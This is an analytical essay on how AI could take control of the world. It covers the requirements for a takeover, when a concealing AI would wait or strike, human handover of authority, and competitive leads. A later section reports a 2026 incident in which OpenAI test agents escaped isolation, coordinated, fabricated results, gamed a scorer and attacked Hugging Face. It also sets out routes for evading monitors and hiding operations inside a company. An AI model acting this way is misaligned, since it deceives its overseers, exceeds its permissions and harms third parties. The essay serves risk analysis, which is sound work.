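Someone who thinks AI still needs a major new idea may have reason to worry about the loop, because AI could speed up the search for that idea too. If advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, doubling the speed of the search would raise the chance of getting one within three years from 28% to 49%, and making it ten times as fast would raise the chance to 96%.

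This assumes that AI speeds up the search for major ideas as much as everything else, which seems unlikely at present. METR's doubling applies to well-defined tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results people can check cheaply, such as making a model run faster, and least with new network designs, which are expensive to test. McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

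Patel is more optimistic about AI's chances. Noahpinion quotes him arguing that AI research is like the kind of mathematics AI is now good at, where extraordinary persistence uncovers results that people could have found but didn't. He notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and credits a recent one with solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for ideas that researchers overlooked and could test on a small model. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but testing a new way of learning may take a large and expensive training run.

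Forethought suggests that if AI researchers had plenty of time to think but few chips for experiments, they might move away from machine learning towards systems that they design explicitly, perhaps without any training. Byrnes's simple core of intelligence would be an obvious target, since he expects it to need very little computing power.

If language models discovered the dangerous kind of AI that Byrnes expects, both sides would have been partly right. Ordinary improvements would have been enough for the companies, which could have kept making language models better until the models made the discovery. Byrnes would still have been right that the dangerous kind of AI works differently. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he imagines it arriving in "an utterly unprepared world". In this case, people would at least have seen AI take over much of AI research beforehand, but the last step could still be as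 sudden as he expects.

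## What would an AI need in order to take control?

An AI that had made its own software a thousand times more efficient could do far more, but it wouldn't yet control anything. If it runs on one company's computers and the company can switch it off, people are still in charge. Control depends on what the AI can get access to, who helps it and whether anyone can stop it. People who expect AI to improve at the same rate may therefore disagree completely about how quickly it could take over.

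A rapid takeover would require at least five things. The AI would have to act for long enough without people noticing or stopping it. It would need computing power to run on, and money to pay for more. It would need people or robots to do physical work. It would need a way to overcome resistance, such as weapons, blackmail or control of other people's computers. And somebody would have to keep supplying its hardware with electricity and spare parts.

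| What the AI would need | How it might get it | What present AI would need for this |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act undetected | Hiding its aims, or getting around the systems that watch it | More of an existing ability |
| Computing power and money | Earning or stealing them, or misusing a company's own computers | More of an existing ability |
| Labour | Paying, persuading or threatening people, or operating robots | More of an existing ability for people, and much wider deployment for robots |
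| Means to overcome resistance | Taking over computers and weapons that people already have, or developing new weapons | More of an existing ability for the first, and possibly an invention for the second |
| Industry that keeps its hardware running | Leaving people at work, or replacing them | Nothing new while people keep working, and otherwise years of deployment or a new way of making things |

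A new invention seems necessary only if the AI has to win by force with unfamiliar weapons, or do without human workers soon after taking control. An AI could also partly make up for lacking one requirement by having more of another. A very intelligent AI might need little money and few robots, while a less intelligent one might succeed if people had already put it in charge of factories and armies.

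### Could human-level AI be enough?

Most older arguments about takeover involve an AI far more intelligent than any person. Bostrom, for example, imagined one that could out-plan everybody, manipulate people and quickly invent cheap, overpowering weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

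His argument relies on the difference between training an AI and running it, which takes far less computing power. He supposed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power used for training could run the AI for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, so its owner could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to fit more copies onto each one.

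The figure of 300 million depends on each copy doing the work of one person. Forethought's warning about slow early AIs implies that this may be too generous. If each copy needed 1,000 seconds to do what a person does in one, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would do the work of about 300,000 people, roughly the staff of a very large company. Better software could later close that gap, but waiting for it would delay the takeover.

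Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, and thinks the AIs would need at least one site of their own that people couldn't easily shut down. Human allies could own it on paper, or the AIs could secretly use a company's computers while appearing to do its work. Once such a site had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He also doesn't think running only a few AIs would make people much safer, because it would leave plenty of computing power unused, and a single escaped copy would have little competition for it.

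Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another against people. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that his argument depends heavily on this assumption. Bribing officials, deploying robots and protecting servers all seem to require something like a central strategist with a detailed, constantly updated picture of the world. It asks what it would take to build a picture as good as the US military's, and how many alarms the attempt would set off.

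This seems a fair criticism of the phrase "human-level". Three hundred million people with no government, army or common purpose are not much of a threat. But people build governments and armies using only human intelligence, and copies of one model might agree more easily because they start with the same training. Karnofsky's AIs would need a shared aim and a lot of organisation, and neither obviously requires a new kind of AI.

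### Who would keep the electricity on?

Some sceptics think the last row of the table is the real obstacle. Power stations need fuel and constant maintenance, and chip factories need materials and machines from all over the world. If an AI killed most people or wrecked the economy, much of the electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would lose power. On this view, AI would have to automate most of industry before it could do without people, which would take years however intelligent it was.

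One reply is that an AI could survive on much less than a modern economy. Solar panels last for decades and chips for years. Suppose everybody disappeared and left behind one AI as able as a top engineer, running on a few chips and a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. The robots could repair each other, collect more panels and chips from empty buildings, and build more robots from scrap. The AI would have no competitors and no deadline, so it could eventually make its own chips with methods too slow for any business.

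A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a takeover would be quick. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take 19 years to go from two to a million. The AI would also have to set up its independent power supply and robots before it attacked, which would give people a chance to notice.

Another reply is that the AI could keep people at work, since a takeover means that people lose control for good, not that they die. Every dictator has depended on farmers, engineers and soldiers, and dictators have often stayed in power because those people couldn't coordinate a mass refusal to obey. An AI that controlled communications and payments might rule in a similar way. So dependence on industry is a good argument against a rapid extinction but a much weaker one against a rapid takeover. That dependence also gives a sensible AI a reason to avoid destructive attacks until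 it can manage without people.

People can also become harder to attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers how to stop engineered pandemics, the weapon in the Sable story. He suggests that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that even a simple boost to the immune system of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the three work independently, they reduce the spread 18-fold. With a disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 people, each patient would then infect an average of 0.8 people, and the outbreak would die out.

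All three measures have to be in place before an attack, and it takes years to improve air quality in most of the world's buildings. Buterin's defences therefore matter most if AI becomes dangerous gradually. They would do little against an AI that went from harmless to extremely capable in a few months, unless people had already installed them for another reason.

### What if people hand over control?

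An AI would hardly need to overcome anyone if people gave it authority. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay that represents only its author's views, argues that we should expect this. In 2016, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut its server-cooling energy use by 40%. Savings like that soon become standard, and companies design their next systems around them. Businesses also connect the best available AI to everything it might improve. So the first AI able to threaten humanity will probably already be running important parts of the economy.

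The essay compares two investment firms whose AIs are equally good at choosing trades. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. It would still make more if its decisions were somewhat worse. For example, ten carefully checked trades of equal size with a 60% success rate produce two more wins than losses, while a thousand unchecked ones with a 55% success rate produce a hundred more. The careful firm might still outlast its rival if one unchecked mistake could bankrupt a company, so some businesses will keep people involved.

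Taking authority back from an AI is harder than not granting it. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. If it later switches the AI off, it lets 100 people die every week whom it could have saved. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes in his honour, but critics objected to the danger and the cost, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. A worldwide AI shutdown would last much longer and would require governments that distrust one another to agree that the threat was real.

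Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite of this eager adoption. In his exchange with Christiano, he predicted that regulation would keep AI from changing the economy much before the end. He wrote that an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but that design time was no longer what delayed vaccines. If he is right, people will give AI less authority, and it would have to seize more. On the MIRI essayist's view, AI needs less ability to take over but has to wait until people have adopted it widely. Neither route obviously needs a breakthrough. Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, people could lose control rapidly, because they might not discover that they can no longer withdraw its authority until they try.

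The essay assumes too quickly that the most powerful AI will also be the most widely used. Companies test their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the first dangerous AI might have no role yet in hospitals or banks. But it might already be doing much of the work inside the company that built it.

### Why might an AI wait?

Concealment is the only requirement in the table that could make an AI's behaviour change suddenly while its abilities improve smoothly. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators waits, while one that can hide everything acts. He thinks an AI might reach the second stage just two hours after the first, so a small improvement in its ability to hide can reverse its best strategy.

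A small increase in an AI's chance of success can switch it from waiting to attacking. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, being caught is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.9 because the AI keeps its position and can try again later. It should then act only if its chance of success is above 90%. If that chance rises steadily from 85% to 95%, the AI will behave perfectly until it passes 90%, and then attack. Operators who judged it only by its behaviour would see no trend before the attack.

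A plan with many steps is hard to hide, even if each step will probably go unnoticed. If a plan takes 20 steps and people have a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they have only a 0.1% chance of noticing each step, it is 98%. A modest improvement on each step can therefore turn a plan that would probably be noticed into one that very likely wouldn't be. The same arithmetic lets a more accurate AI complete longer tasks.

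Yudkowsky adds that the approach to this threshold may look like good news. A weaker AI that partly understands its situation will avoid some actions because people would object to them, and its developers will probably be pleased that it has learned to behave. He also compares the outcome with the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that there was no reason to expect an attack a tenth as large a year earlier, and that even if a smaller attack had come first, the world would have responded to it quite differently.

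Karnofsky describes a similar threshold among many AIs, which he compares to people who want to overthrow a government. Such people mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, but quickly join a revolt once they see others doing so and think they can win. He therefore expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough.

The weak point in these arguments is their assumption about the value of waiting. A company may replace a model after a few months, retrain it, or switch it off. If waiting were worth only a tenth as much to the AI as a successful takeover, it should act whenever its chance of success is above 10%, and most such attempts would fail visibly. An AI would be more patient if it expected its successors to share its aims. So an AI would wait quietly for a long time only if it cared about the distant future, understood its own position, and trusted either that it would survive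 or that a later model would complete the takeover. These are strong assumptions to make about the first AI that can hide competently.

### What happened when AIs acted early?

Companies have already caught AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed information about their best internal models. METR documented 44 such incidents. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, others made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

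A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI had reduced some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them still found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

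The agents were trying to pass their tasks, not to take over anything. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks, but they thought the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't included a check on how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully at the start.

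The agents behaved towards the scorer much as Yudkowsky predicts. They were able to cheat but held back because they expected to be caught. They did not behave this way towards people. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This suggests that an AI may conceal things carefully from whatever it thinks is judging it and pay little attention to everyone else. The agents also had no reason to wait for a better opportunity, because their runs ended in a few days and they wanted only to pass a test.

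The early failures therefore don't refute the threshold argument, which concerns an AI with long-term aims. But they show that AIs with short-term aims can reveal dangerous abilities before any AI can hide them completely, so people are getting warnings. Karnofsky predicted in 2022 that companies would occasionally catch individual AIs stealing, lying or exploiting security flaws, and that the world would go on using AI. However, we would expect the same incidents if AIs never had any aim beyond good test scores, and nobody can count the AIs that hid successfully.

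### How close was it to a takeover?

The July agents went furthest on coordination, which Karnofsky had assumed. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The agents developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing tasks, and some risked failing their own tests so that the others could learn something. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* had expressed doubt that an AI population could coordinate fluently. Agents in 2026 could do so to some extent without anyone designing them to, but their similar tasks gave them a common interest. AIs working for different companies on different jobs wouldn't automatically have one.

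The agents also got past OpenAI's isolation more than once. Shivam reports that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. People could still shut the system down, but one shutdown did not solve the problem. OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it in early July, and on 8 July the agents found another way to communicate.

The agents had almost nothing else that an AI would need to take control. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. The investigation doesn't describe them having their own income, human workforce, robots or electricity supply. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained deliberately falsified commands, but these were small tests that an investigator could easily spot. The evidence is limited because METR didn't have all of the agents' communications, relied on often unreliable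 AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and looked only at a limited period. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that period ended.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed than this list might suggest. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was speaking for herself and not for METR. (Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies was based on an earlier report of hers.)

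She envisions a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems that should detect it. They recruit newer, more capable models, which make the operation harder to remove. Meanwhile the company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company develops its next models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models, and the AIs could seize power by force.

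On this route, the AI gets most of what it needs without a new invention. The company provides computing power, customers provide money, and people keep industry running. Cotra thought AI would probably be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within six months. One reader listed other ways to take over, from advanced nanotechnology to a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available that soon. Another pointed out that Cotra's estimate covered only the hidden operation, a much smaller claim than a takeover in six months.

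Cotra's "50%" measures how the agents behaved: how many worked together, how ambitious their aims were, how long they pursued them and how much they deceived. The remaining half may be much harder, because it includes staying hidden for months from a company that is now looking. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger isolation, less internet access, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and quicker pauses when it couldn't explain an alert. Cotra worries that later agents would hide better and that a company might cover up the problem, and she is not sure people will get another warning this clear.

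Little about the attack suggests that a major breakthrough is still needed. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. OpenAI called the unreleased model the "highly-persistent internal model". If that name is accurate, the agents differed from earlier ones mostly in how long they kept trying, and companies deliberately improve that sort of ability.

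### Would rivals catch up?

One company's AI would find it much harder to take over if other companies had AIs nearly as capable. But Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought that even a seven-day lead might let the first AI shut down or restrict every competitor, if that AI improved quickly enough near the end.

People often quote the seven days without the rest of the passage, which describes two deliberately extreme cases. In the first, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that they can't use one another's improvements, and one project makes a basic advance that nobody else has. In the second, many projects build similar AIs and constantly share or sell their discoveries. Projects that fall behind can then catch up easily, much as China grew by about 8% a year while Australia, which was already rich, grew by 3%. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with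 humans this way because human genetic improvements never spread to them. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first case, mainly because he expected AI to gain so much from improving itself, but he admitted that the success of open-source chess programs had made the second more believable to him.

Companies in 2026 fit neither description neatly. The leading projects are few, and they keep much of their research secret. But nearly all of them build transformers, so an improvement that works for one will often work for another. Secrecy also hasn't protected them for long. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

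Four months is a long time compared with seven days, so R1 doesn't show that rivals would catch up soon enough. What a lead is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. If two companies follow the same path and one is a fixed time behind, the gap in the efficiency of their software is:

| Time for software efficiency to double | Advantage from a 7-day lead | Advantage from a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
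| Six months (Forethought's estimate of the present pace) | 1.03 times | 1.6 times |
| One month | 1.2 times | 16 times |
| Nine days | 1.7 times | About 12,000 times |
| One day | 128 times | Far beyond any plausible limit |

At roughly the present pace of progress, a week's lead gives almost no advantage. Even with a doubling time of nine days, which is at the fast end of the estimates for automated AI research, the leader would be less than twice as efficient as its rivals. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead would be decisive only if progress were faster still, or if the leader found something its rivals couldn't reproduce in a week. His extreme example, which he doesn't find plausible, is a trick that produces superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology five seconds after someone discovers it. A competitor would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time.

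If a software feedback loop shortened the doubling time to a month, a company with a four-month lead, as OpenAI had in 2024, would have software 16 times as efficient as its rival's. That advantage might still not be enough to take control of the world, because factories and robots improve more slowly than software. But it could help a lot in cyberattacks on other companies, which need no new factories or robots and could be over in days. The leader might then be able to stop its rivals from catching up, even before it had met most of the other requirements for a takeover.

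Rival AIs would protect people only if they stayed on people's side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs owned by different companies would make little difference if the AIs were willing to cooperate against humans. Even AIs that compete with one another might leave people behind. Yudkowsky describes a case in which the AIs could all trade improvements that a human brain can't install, and would see no profit in helping people keep up. He compares the humans in this case to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

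A commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong essay about the danger of superintelligence, points out that a vastly more capable AI would arrive in a very different world from today's if AIs about as good as people at programming, research and computer security had already existed for several years. People could have used those earlier AIs to find security flaws, watch for hidden operations and build defences like Buterin's. But they might also have put the earlier AIs in charge of so much that the new one could take control just by persuading them to cooperate.
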